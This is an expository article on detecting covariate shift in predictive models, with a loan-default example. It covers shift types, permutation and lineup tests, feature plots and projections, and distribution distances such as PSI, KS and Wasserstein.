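# Detecting covariate shift: plots, distances between distributions and two-sample tests

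## What is covariate shift, and what would count as detecting it?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs, which statisticians call covariates, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a lender fits a model to several years of past loans to estimate the chance of default. The inputs, x, are features such as income, existing debt and length of employment, and the outcome, y, is either default or repayment. If the lender then opens branches in a poorer district, the new applicants will differ from the old ones, but an applicant with given features may be exactly as likely to default as before.

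Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Shimodaira said the name had failed to indicate the context, because a senior colleague had to ask where it came from.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

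The joint distribution of features and outcomes splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes who applies, and the second, p(y|x), gives the probability of each outcome for an applicant with features x. P is the reference distribution, from which the past data came, and Q is the current one. Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between P and Q, but p(y|x) is the same in both.

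The joint distribution also factors as p(y) p(x|y), which gives a second kind of change, called label shift. The frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes, but the distribution of features among defaulters and among repayers, p(x|y), stays the same. This would happen if a rival bank took half of the customers who would have repaid, drawing evenly from every kind of repayer. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, the same sort of people apply, but a recession has made each of them more likely to default.

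Made-up figures show how the three differ. Let income be the only feature, with two values, low and high.

| Situation | Share with low income | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Covariate shift | 54.3% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Label shift | 54.3% | 36.8% | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Concept shift | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |

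In the label shift row, the overall default rate has doubled, but low earners make up the same share of defaulters (80%) and of repayers (about 46%) as in the reference row. The default rate has risen within each income group, so a model that learned the old rates will be wrong about both groups. Label shift therefore normally changes p(y|x) as well as p(y).

Definitions of covariate shift vary. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions and found one under which p(y|x) does change. Their own definition adds a causal condition to the one above, so that covariate shift arises only where the features determine the outcome, and label shift only where the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, drops the causal condition and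 asks only which conditional distribution stays fixed. Tasche also treats a mixed case, in which a covariate shift and a label shift follow one another, and real changes in a loan book could easily be of this kind. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions may both hold at once when the features determine the label with certainty.

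### The two-sample problem

Detecting a shift starts with a reference sample of n observations from P and a current sample of m observations from Q. The current sample usually lacks outcomes. In consumer credit, outcomes take 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore defines detection using the inputs alone, as a test of the null hypothesis P = Q against the alternative P ≠ Q, where P and Q now stand for the distributions of x.

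Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so a difference alone doesn't show that the distribution has changed. A two-sample test summarizes the difference as one number, the test statistic, and compares it with the values that chance would produce. The p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. It is often misread as the probability that nothing has changed. The analyst fixes a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and reports a shift when the p-value is at or below it.

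Such a procedure can report a shift when there is none, or miss a real one. The false alarm rate is the probability of the first error, and a valid test keeps it at or below the chosen level. Power is the probability of detecting a shift of a given kind and size, and it depends on n, m and the statistic. A test that compares average incomes has very little power against a change that makes the rich richer and the poor poorer but leaves the average unchanged, even if the change is large. So "no shift found" means little unless we know which shifts the test had a fair chance of finding.

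Standard tests assume that observations are sampled independently, so knowing one gives no information about another. If P = Q as well, shuffling the pooled observations between the reference and current samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This property is called exchangeability, and it is slightly weaker than independence with P = Q. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next.

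### The permutation test

Exchangeability is enough to build a test without knowing anything about the shape of P or Q. The steps are these:

1. Choose a statistic T before looking at the data, for example the absolute difference between the two mean incomes.
2. Compute T for the actual reference and current samples.
3. Pool all n + m observations, shuffle them, call the first n "reference" and the rest "current", and compute T again.
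4. Repeat the shuffle L times, and count the number b of shuffles in which T is at least as large as the actual value.
5. Take (b + 1)/(L + 1) as the p-value.

*Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives this formula alongside the full version, which goes through all (n + m)! orderings and soon becomes too much to compute. The full version is still manageable for a very small example. Suppose three reference applicants have incomes of 30, 34 and 41 thousand, and three current ones have incomes of 22, 25 and 28 thousand. The means are 35 and 25, so T = 10. The six people can be split into a first and a second group of three in 20 ways, and only the actual split and its mirror image give a difference of 10. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is above the 0.05 level even though every current applicant earns less than every reference applicant.

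The p-value is valid because, if the null hypothesis is true, the actual arrangement is just one more shuffle, and its T is no more likely than any other to be the largest of the L + 1 values. The chance that it lands among the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. The 1 added in the formula counts the actual arrangement. Without it, the p-value could be exactly zero, the error named in the title of *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

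This argument holds for any choice of T. *DOMIC* (2026) states the general result that, under exchangeability, the permutation p-value is valid for any function of the sample. A poor choice of statistic reduces power but does not change the false alarm rate, so the same five steps work for a difference of means, a distance between whole distributions or the accuracy of a trained classifier. The classifier must either be retrained after each shuffle or be tested on data that it did not see in training.

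Strictly, the hypothesis under test is exchangeability, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, and P = Q implies it only when the sampling is sound. If loans come in clusters, such as several to one household or employer, the test can reject even when P has not changed. A large p-value does not establish exchangeability, and *DOMIC* proves that no procedure can do so for a single series of observations.

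### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

Even if the test rejects, the sampling was sound and p(x) really has changed, this is covariate shift only if p(y|x) has stayed the same, and we can't tell that from the inputs alone. In the table above, the covariate shift and label shift rows have the same share of low-income applicants, 54.3%, but the overall default rate is 13.1% in one and 25% in the other. A lender with ten million new applications and no outcomes could not tell which row applied.

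Label shift generally changes the input distribution, not just in this example. The new distribution is a reweighted mix of the old groups, q(x) = Σ p(x|y) q(y), where q denotes the current distribution and the sum runs over the outcomes. With two outcomes, the mix stays the same only if defaulters and repayers have identically distributed features, in which case the features would be useless for prediction. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, finds that the data cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift even when samples are so large that the reference distribution and the current inputs are known perfectly. Telling them apart therefore requires an assumption. If p(x|y) has not changed, any change in p(x) must come from a change in p(y), as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) argues. If p(y|x) has not changed,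 the same evidence points to covariate shift.

Pure concept shift is worse, because it leaves no trace in the inputs. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. A model fitted to loans from 2008 scored loans from the next ten years, while four monitors tracked its inputs and predictions. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of a growing share of loans, from 3% in the first year to 25% in the later ones, and left the features unchanged. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before in every year. The readings could not have changed, because each monitor depended only on the features and a fixed model. The result therefore confirms this reasoning, and that the code leaked no outcomes, more than it shows anything about loans.

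In the same study, Solozobov also added random noise to income and two other features, once with the outcomes unchanged and once with up to 20% of them reversed. The two versions again gave identical readings. The first was meant to represent covariate shift, but Solozobov concedes that adding noise to recorded income while holding outcomes fixed also weakens the link between recorded income and default. So even this deliberately constructed shift was not purely covariate, and no monitor could have revealed that.

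A concept may pass through stages that change p(x) as it moves to its new position, even if the first and last stages have the same input distribution. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that an analyst who watches the intermediate windows may be able to follow the change without labels. Comparing only the start with the end would miss it.

Knowing the outcomes for some current cases helps in checking for covariate shift, but only to a limited extent. Under covariate shift, if each reference case is weighted by q(x)/p(x), the model's weighted errors should have the same distribution as its errors on current cases. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives a diagnostic for the assumption from the theory of such weighted samples. A clear mismatch refutes covariate shift, but a match does not prove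 it, since different relations between x and y can produce the same distribution of errors. Testing directly whether p(y|x) is equal in the two samples is harder. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that when x is continuous, any test that controls its false alarm rate for all distributions has no power against any alternative. A useful test therefore needs extra assumptions, for instance that p(y|x) varies smoothly with x.

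The two samples must also overlap in x. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) divides the total difference between two labelled samples into a part due to x and a part due to y given x. The total cannot exceed ln 2, so the more easily one can tell from x alone which sample a case came from, the smaller the second part can be. If the old applicants were all salaried and the new ones are all self-employed, we cannot compare old and new default rates for the same kind of applicant. If no applicant profile occurs in both samples, a single unchanged p(y|x) is consistent with everyone repaying in the reference sample and everyone defaulting in the current one. For this reason, Shai Ben-David, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, called the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts what p(y|x) can look like.

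Comparing inputs can therefore detect only a change in p(x). Calling that change covariate shift also claims that p(y|x) has stayed the same, and support for that claim has to come from knowledge of how the data arose or from outcomes. Whether the change harms the model is a separate question.

### Plots, distances and tests

Plots, distances and two-sample tests provide different evidence of a change in p(x). A plot of incomes in the old and new samples shows what changed. For example, the whole distribution may have moved down, or a second peak may have appeared at the minimum wage. A distance measures the size of the change, so the lender can rank features by how much they shifted or compare this month with the last. A test assesses whether chance could explain a difference of that size.

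Plots, distances and two-sample tests can't replace one another. A distance computed from two samples is generally above zero even when the distributions they come from, P and Q, are identical, because the samples themselves differ. A test's p-value tends to fall as the samples grow, even if the gap between P and Q stays the same, so it is a bad measure of the size of that gap.

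## What can plots of the features show, and when do they mislead?

A plot can show differences that a single number misses. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Data on Display*, two groups of 100 people have means that differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, but a density curve with a tick for each person suggests that the second group consists of two subgroups.

### Plots of a single feature

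A histogram divides the range of a feature into bins and draws a bar for each. To compare two samples, the analyst overlays two histograms with the same bins and plots shares rather than counts, because the sample sizes n and m usually differ. A density curve is a smoothed histogram, made by placing a small bump on each observation and adding the bumps up. The analyst chooses the width of the bins or bumps. If it is too narrow, the plot is full of chance spikes, and if it is too wide, real patterns disappear.

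Default widths are often too wide for this purpose. Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *Looks Good To Me* that common rules for setting them assume a single bell-shaped hump, so they oversmooth anything else. An analyst who sees nothing wrong in the default plot has no reason to adjust the width by hand. Correll and colleagues showed people sets of 20 plots, 19 of which showed random samples from a normal distribution. In the other plot, 20% of the observations had exactly the same value, as might happen if a lender's software began to fill in missing incomes with a default figure. When the plots were oversmoothed density curves, 35% of participants found the odd one out. When each observation was a faint dot, so that identical values piled up into a dark spot, 85% found it.

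Narrow bins can reveal habits as well as errors. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) uses 10-cent bins to plot the tips left by 244 restaurant parties. The plot shows peaks at whole and half dollars, which dollar-wide bins would have hidden.

A cumulative distribution plot needs no bins or smoothing. For each value t, it shows the share of the sample at or below t. A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows each percentile of the current sample against the same percentile of the reference sample. Here and in the table below, the reference sample is on the horizontal axis. If the distributions are the same, the points lie near the diagonal. If each current percentile equals a + b times the reference percentile, the points lie on a straight line with intercept a and slope b.

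| Change in the current sample | Histogram or density curve | Cumulative plot | Q-Q plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values rise by the same amount | Same shape, further right | Same curve, further right | Line above the diagonal and parallel to it |
| Wider spread, same center | Lower and wider hump | Flatter curve that crosses the old one | Line steeper than the diagonal |
| Longer upper tail | Thin strip on the right, easy to miss | Slightly lower curve near the top | Points bend upward at the right end |
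| Many records share one value | Tall, narrow spike, if the width allows | Vertical jump | Horizontal run of points |

The Q-Q plot is the best of these for comparing tails, but its end points are the least reliable. With 100 applicants, the top point depends on the single highest income in each sample. Axis ranges can also mislead. One income of ten million squeezes all the others into the left edge of a plot, and different distributions can look identical in two panels with separately scaled axes.

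Missing values need their own plot because plotting software usually drops them. If half of the current applicants leave the income field blank, the histogram of the other half may look unchanged. A bar chart of the share of missing values in each sample shows the difference.

### Categories and pairs of features

For a categorical feature such as the purpose of a loan, a bar chart shows each category's shares of the reference and current data side by side. A new category has a bar only for the current data. The viewer chooses which categories to merge, so a new purpose can be hidden in "other". It can also be missing from the chart if the list of categories comes from the reference data.

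A scatter plot of two features can reveal a change in how they relate, even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. For example, high earners may start to ask for small loans and low earners for large ones. The main danger is overplotting. If the software draws the current sample last, its points cover the reference sample and hide or exaggerate the overlap between the two. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) recommend small, transparent points drawn in random order in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

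### Sample size and the number of features

Two small samples from the same distribution can look very different. If a histogram bar should contain 20% of applicants and each sample has 30 applicants, the gap between the two samples' bars has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, half the bar's expected height. With 3,000 applicants in each sample, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

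In large samples the curves are smooth, but a rare subgroup is hard to see. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses a financial dataset in which 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%, are fraudulent. Suppose all of this fraud were new, and the tallest bar of a histogram represented 10% of transactions and was 300 pixels high. The frauds would add 5 pixels if they all fell into one bar, and half a pixel per bar if spread over ten. A logarithmic axis helps only if the frauds lie where there are few other transactions.

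With 300 features, there are 300 single-feature plots and 44,850 scatter plots of pairs. Few people will look at them all carefully. Plots can also mislead by chance. If one plot in 20 looks striking by chance, about 15 of the 300 single-feature plots will look striking even when nothing has changed.

### Principal component plots

A projection replaces the features with two coordinates, so one scatter plot can show every observation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The plot usually shows the data along the first two directions. The result depends on units, so unless the analyst rescales the features, income in dollars will affect the plot far more than years of employment. If the analyst fits PCA to the reference sample, a feature that was constant there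 has no influence on the plot, however much it changes later.

A shift can be clearer in a low-variance principal component than in a high-variance one. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, worked out how each component responds to a change in normally distributed data. For example, if two standardized features, such as income and loan size, have a correlation of 0.9, the first component is their sum and the second their difference, each divided by √2. Their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, so the first accounts for 95% of the total. If average income rises by one standard deviation while average loan size stays the same, the mean of each component moves by 1/√2, or about 0.71. That is 0.51 standard deviations of the first component but 2.24 of the second. The second component moves more relative to its spread because it measures departures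 from the usual relation between income and loan size, and a rise in income alone is such a departure.

There are exceptions. If both means rise equally, only the first component moves. If the variance of one feature falls, the first component usually responds more. In Tveten's simulations with 20 and 100 features, the components with the least variance were the most sensitive on average, but this depended heavily on the correlations between features and the type of change. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) reports the same pattern for systems that already move between several normal states.

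The first two principal components may also capture very little of the variance. When De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers, the first two components accounted for only 6.6% of it. Groups that overlap in such a plot may be far apart on a later component.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Two popular alternatives, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), try to keep neighbors together rather than preserve all distances. A plane has too little room to preserve all the distances from a high-dimensional space. For example, 101 points can be equally far from one another in 100 dimensions, but at most three can in a plane. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the resulting crowding problem, in which distant points may collapse together and distinct clusters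 may overlap.

For each point i, t-SNE first computes how similar every other point j is to it:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points k other than i. The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the points around a plane to reduce the mismatch between the original similarities and those in the plane, which follow a different formula. UMAP works in a similar way but pulls neighbors together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter. Because σᵢ adapts to local crowding, a dense cluster and a sparse one can appear the same size in the plot. The distances between clusters also mean little, as de Bodt and colleagues warn.

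Bergam and colleagues prove that how separate clusters look can be just as uninformative. Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator above by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% further apart than points in the same one, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots. So if the reference and current samples form two separate clusters in the plot, they may differ enormously or hardly at all.

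This property is useful because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters out that added amount. The islands may therefore reflect a real difference, but the gap between them doesn't measure the size of that difference.

t-SNE is worse at showing outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot place a point further from the others than about 3.3 times the diameter of those others, however extreme the point was in the original data. In their experiments, this ratio rarely exceeded 0.2. They also plotted 5,050 of the financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

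Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters until they added one point at the overall mean. A blank record would land near the mean if the lender's software filled each missing feature with its average. UMAP was less sensitive to such a point.

The most relevant evidence for shift detection comes from biology. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) examined plots of cells from mouse embryos grown inside or outside the uterus, much as an analyst might overlay reference and current data. For each cell, they computed the share of its nearest neighbors that came from the same group, both in the full data and in the UMAP plot. With one way of preparing the data, the groups were well mixed in the full data but less so in the plot. With another,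 the full data contained completely unmixed populations, but the plot looked well mixed. When they changed the number of neighbors from 5 to 50, populations that had seemed to exist in only one group could disappear.

Chari and Pachter concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counter-productive for exploring data. They also trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and the result preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argued that the plots shouldn't be judged by how well they preserve distances. Predicting a cell's type from its neighbors was correct more than 90% of the time in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, compared with less than 62% in the elephant and two-component PCA plots. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, but recommend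 using the plots to generate hypotheses to check in the full data.

Lause and colleagues have a good case when the goal is to find cell types. But they answer only the elephant argument, not the finding about mixing, and an analyst looking for a shift wants to know whether two samples mix. A UMAP plot colored by sample can suggest where to look, but neither separation nor overlap in the plot is good evidence without a check on the original features.

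### The lineup protocol

Buja and colleagues proposed the lineup, named after the police procedure, to turn a viewer's impression of a plot into a test. To look for a shift, the analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "current" 19 times, and draws the same kind of plot after each shuffle. A program places the real plot at a random position among these 19, and a viewer picks the one that looks most different. If nothing has changed, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct pick gives a p-value of 0.05.

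This is a permutation test with human judgment as the test statistic. Nobody has to specify in advance what kind of difference to look for, and the viewer doesn't have to be able to explain the choice. Characteristics that both samples share, such as a long upper tail, don't help the viewer identify the real plot, because they appear in all 20.

Like any permutation test, the protocol assumes exchangeability. In one of Buja and colleagues' lineups, HSBC's daily share returns from 1998 to 2005 stand out from shuffled versions because turbulent days come in runs. The viewer must not have seen the real plot before, so analysts can test themselves only once on a given dataset. All 20 plots must also use the same bins, axes and colors, and the analyst must not choose them to make the real difference look striking.

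With several viewers, Buja and colleagues compute the p-value from a binomial distribution. If two viewers both pick the real plot out of 20, the p-value is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. This assumes that the viewers choose independently. A second viewer guards against the first one's inattention but adds no data. If both respond to the same things in the same 20 plots, they will nearly always agree, and the probability that both pick the real plot by chance is still close to 1 in 20.

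Lineups are especially useful for projections. A t-SNE or UMAP plot of the pooled data doesn't use the labels, so the analyst can keep one layout and shuffle only the colors. If the projection uses the labels, the analyst must recompute it after every shuffle. Buja and colleagues show why with data on 72 leukemia patients and 3,571 genes, which they projected to separate three types of the disease as well as possible. Most of the plots with shuffled labels also showed separate groups, although the real plot showed the clearest separation. With so many features and so few patients, some direction will separate almost any grouping.

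Lineups for 300 features would require people to look at 6,000 plots. Viewers also notice gaps and edges more readily than small deviations in a large pattern. Buja and colleagues also suggest a training exercise, the "Rorschach", in which analysts look only at shuffled plots and learn how often they see structure that isn't there.

### The MNIST sixes

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and its official split into training and test images is supposed to be random. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two sets, their tests detected a shift. To identify it, they trained a classifier to tell training images from test images and looked at the ones it classified most confidently, many of which were sixes. They then subtracted the average six in one set from the average six in the other. The difference showed that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the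 test sixes are more open and centered.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes, below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (about 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels in an image). Strictly, this p-value is too small, because Rabanser and colleagues chose the sixes after looking at the same data, which Buja and colleagues warn against. Multiplying it by ten, to account for the ten digits available, gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is still below the threshold.

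Rabanser and colleagues write that the shift does not look "particularly significant to the human eye", and they found no harm to the model when they checked. Someone looking through the individual sixes would probably have missed the shift, because one person's handwriting differs from another's far more than the two averages differ. Averaging cancels out that variation, but the researchers knew to average the sixes only because of the results from a test and a classifier.

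## How far apart are two distributions of a single feature?

A distance condenses the difference between two distributions into one number. Model-monitoring software offers many methods for comparing distributions. Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* mentions more than 20, including tests as well as distances. Six of the most common distances are total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, the population stability index (PSI), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance and the Wasserstein-1 distance. Mathematicians call some of them "divergences" because they break rules that distances on a map obey. For example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q can differ from the one from Q to P.

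### Six distances on one example

Suppose a lender sorts applicants' incomes into three bands, low, middle and high, spaced one unit apart. The reference shares are P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the current shares are Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The low band's share has fallen by 10 percentage points and the high band's has risen by 10. Below, pᵢ and qᵢ are the reference and current shares of band i.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

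TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

Total variation is the smallest share of applicants who would have to change bands to turn P into Q. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) suggests reporting the overlap, which is 1 minus total variation, because people without statistical training can understand it. Here the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the two distributions have 90% of their probability in common.

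The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.030

KL(P‖Q) measures how much evidence one applicant drawn from P provides, on average, that the source is P rather than Q. Over 100 such applicants, the evidence adds up to about 3.05, so the data are typically e^3.05, or about 21, times as probable under P as under Q. In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) is about 0.032.

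The two directions can differ far more than this. Suppose a new loan purpose accounts for 10% of current applications, and the old purposes keep their relative proportions. KL(P‖Q) is then only 0.105, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the new purpose has probability zero under P and a single application with that purpose is enough to rule out P.

PSI, which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models, adds the two directions together:

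PSI = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≈ 0.063

The sum is symmetric, but it is infinite whenever either part is.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing P and Q with their average, M, which is (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) in the example:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ≈ 0.008

M has some probability wherever P or Q does, so JS is always finite. It is 0.036 for the new loan purpose. Many programs report the square root of JS as the "Jensen-Shannon distance", which is about 0.088 in the income example. Some also use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1.

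The last two distances use cumulative shares, which are (0.5, 0.8, 1) for P and (0.4, 0.7, 1) for Q. The KS distance is the largest gap between them, 0.1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. The curves are 0.1 apart over two intervals of one unit each, so the area is 0.2. This distance is also the least work needed to turn P into Q, where work is the share of applicants moved times how far they move. Moving 10% of applicants two units gives the same 0.2. If the bands are $20,000 apart, the Wasserstein-1 distance is $4,000.

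| Distance | Example | Range | Symmetric? | Needs bins? | Depends on units? | Where only one distribution has mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Finite; 1 if there is no overlap |
| KL | 0.030 or 0.032 | 0 to ∞ | No | Yes | No | KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q lacks the mass |
| JS | 0.008 | 0 to ln 2 (0.69) | Yes | Yes | No | Finite; ln 2 if there is no overlap |
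| PSI | 0.063 | 0 to ∞ | Yes | Yes | No | Infinite |
| KS | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | No | No | Finite; 1 if all of one lies below the other |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.2 | 0 to ∞ | Yes | No | Yes | Finite; grows with the gap |

The column on bins refers to samples of a continuous feature. Hardly any exact income, for example, occurs in both samples, so without bins the total variation between them would be close to 1 even if the distribution had not changed. An analyst can use smoothed density curves instead of bins. For a categorical feature, the categories serve as the bins.

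### Order, units and extreme values

Total variation, KL, JS and PSI ignore the order of the bins. If we swap the middle and high bands in the example, P becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and Q becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The same 10% of applicants now move up one band instead of two. Those four distances and the KS distance stay the same, but Wasserstein-1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

Ignoring order is an advantage when a feature has no natural order. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of whether a customer applied at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The KS and Wasserstein-1 distances would depend on the arbitrary order in which the analyst listed these four options.

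Once two samples no longer overlap, most of the distances stop growing. In the small example from the first section, the reference incomes were 30, 34 and 41 thousand and the current ones 22, 25 and 28 thousand. The KS distance is already 1, and it would still be 1 if each current income fell by another 20 thousand. Wasserstein-1, which for samples of equal size is the average gap between the sorted values, would rise from 10 thousand to 30 thousand. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, reports the same pattern in simulations, where doubling the gap between two separate distributions left JS and KS at their maximum but increased Wasserstein-1 in proportion.

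The KS distance can also miss changes away from the largest gap. In one of NannyML's simulations, the reference distribution had two peaks, and the KS distance was the same whether only the right peak moved or both did. JS and Wasserstein-1 were larger when both moved. But Wasserstein-1 was the same when one peak moved a long way as when both moved half as far, while JS differed between these two cases.

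Extreme values are the main weakness of Wasserstein-1. If a clerk types the income of one of 1,000 current applicants as $10 million instead of $50,000, the distance can rise by almost $10,000, while total variation and the KS distance change by at most 0.001. NannyML advises against Wasserstein-1 for features with extreme outliers.

Wasserstein-1 is in the units of the feature, so a lender can't directly compare a distance of $4,000 for income with one of six months for length of employment. Dividing each distance by the feature's standard deviation in the reference sample solves this, but one huge value in that sample inflates the standard deviation and can make a real shift look small. Taking logarithms of income reduces the influence of such values. This changes Wasserstein-1 but not the KS distance, which depends only on the order of the incomes.

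### Bins and empty bins

PSI can change completely with the choice of bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) describes ten bins that each hold 10% of the reference sample. In the current sample the shares alternate between 5% and 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.275. If neighboring bins are merged in pairs, each of the five new bins holds 20% of both samples, and PSI is zero. Merging bins can hide differences between the samples, but it can never increase total variation, KL, JS or PSI.

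Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend bins that each hold the same share of the reference sample, or a bank's existing rating grades. They advise against bins of equal width for skewed features. With incomes up to ten million, for example, ten bins of equal width would put nearly everyone in the first. But bins with equal shares can miss changes in the tails, because the outer bins are wide. If the top bin starts at $120,000, every income above that could double without changing PSI.

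Narrow bins are more likely to be empty, and a single bin that is empty in only one of the samples makes PSI infinite. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports simulations in which PSI was finite in only 4 of 1,800 comparisons. Each comparison was between 1,000 values from a normal distribution and 50, 100 or 1,000 values from another normal distribution, whose mean was between 0 and 2.5 standard deviations higher. A standard Python routine set the bins.

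Ten bins with equal shares are much safer, but they can still be empty. In a sample of 50, each bin has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of being empty, or 0.5%, so about 5% of such samples have at least one empty bin. Rare categories are missing more often. A category that holds 2% of the reference distribution is missing from 36% of samples of 50.

Programs avoid the infinite value in different ways, and this choice alone can decide whether the lender sees an alarm. Some replace a share of zero with a small constant. If an empty bin should hold 10% of applicants, it adds 0.69 to PSI with a constant of 0.0001 but only 0.21 with a constant of 0.01. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* proposes adding a small amount to both shares inside the logarithm, which is equivalent to spreading one extra case evenly over the bins.

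Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, use a version of PSI that skips any bin that is empty in the current sample. Oddly, this means a bin expected to hold five of 50 applicants adds 0.13 to PSI if it holds one, but nothing if it holds none.

A lender can avoid most of these problems by merging sparse bins before looking at the current data, or by using JS. Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest an expected count of at least five per bin in both samples, or ten if the feature is skewed.

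### Why the estimate is above zero without a shift

Estimated distances are generally above zero even when P = Q, as noted in the first section. The samples still differ by chance, and these differences can't cancel out because a distance is never negative.

For PSI we can work out how large this bias is. Let p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ be the shares of bin i in the two samples, and pᵢ its true share in both distributions. When the sample shares are close to the true one, ln(p̂ᵢ/q̂ᵢ) is approximately (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)/pᵢ, so

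PSI ≈ Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)²/pᵢ

The difference p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Each bin therefore adds (1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) on average. Over B bins, the terms 1 − pᵢ add up to B − 1, which gives

average PSI with no shift ≈ (1/n + 1/m)(B − 1)

PSI is distributed approximately as (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. With 10 bins, a very large reference sample and 50 current applicants, the average PSI is 9/50 = 0.18.

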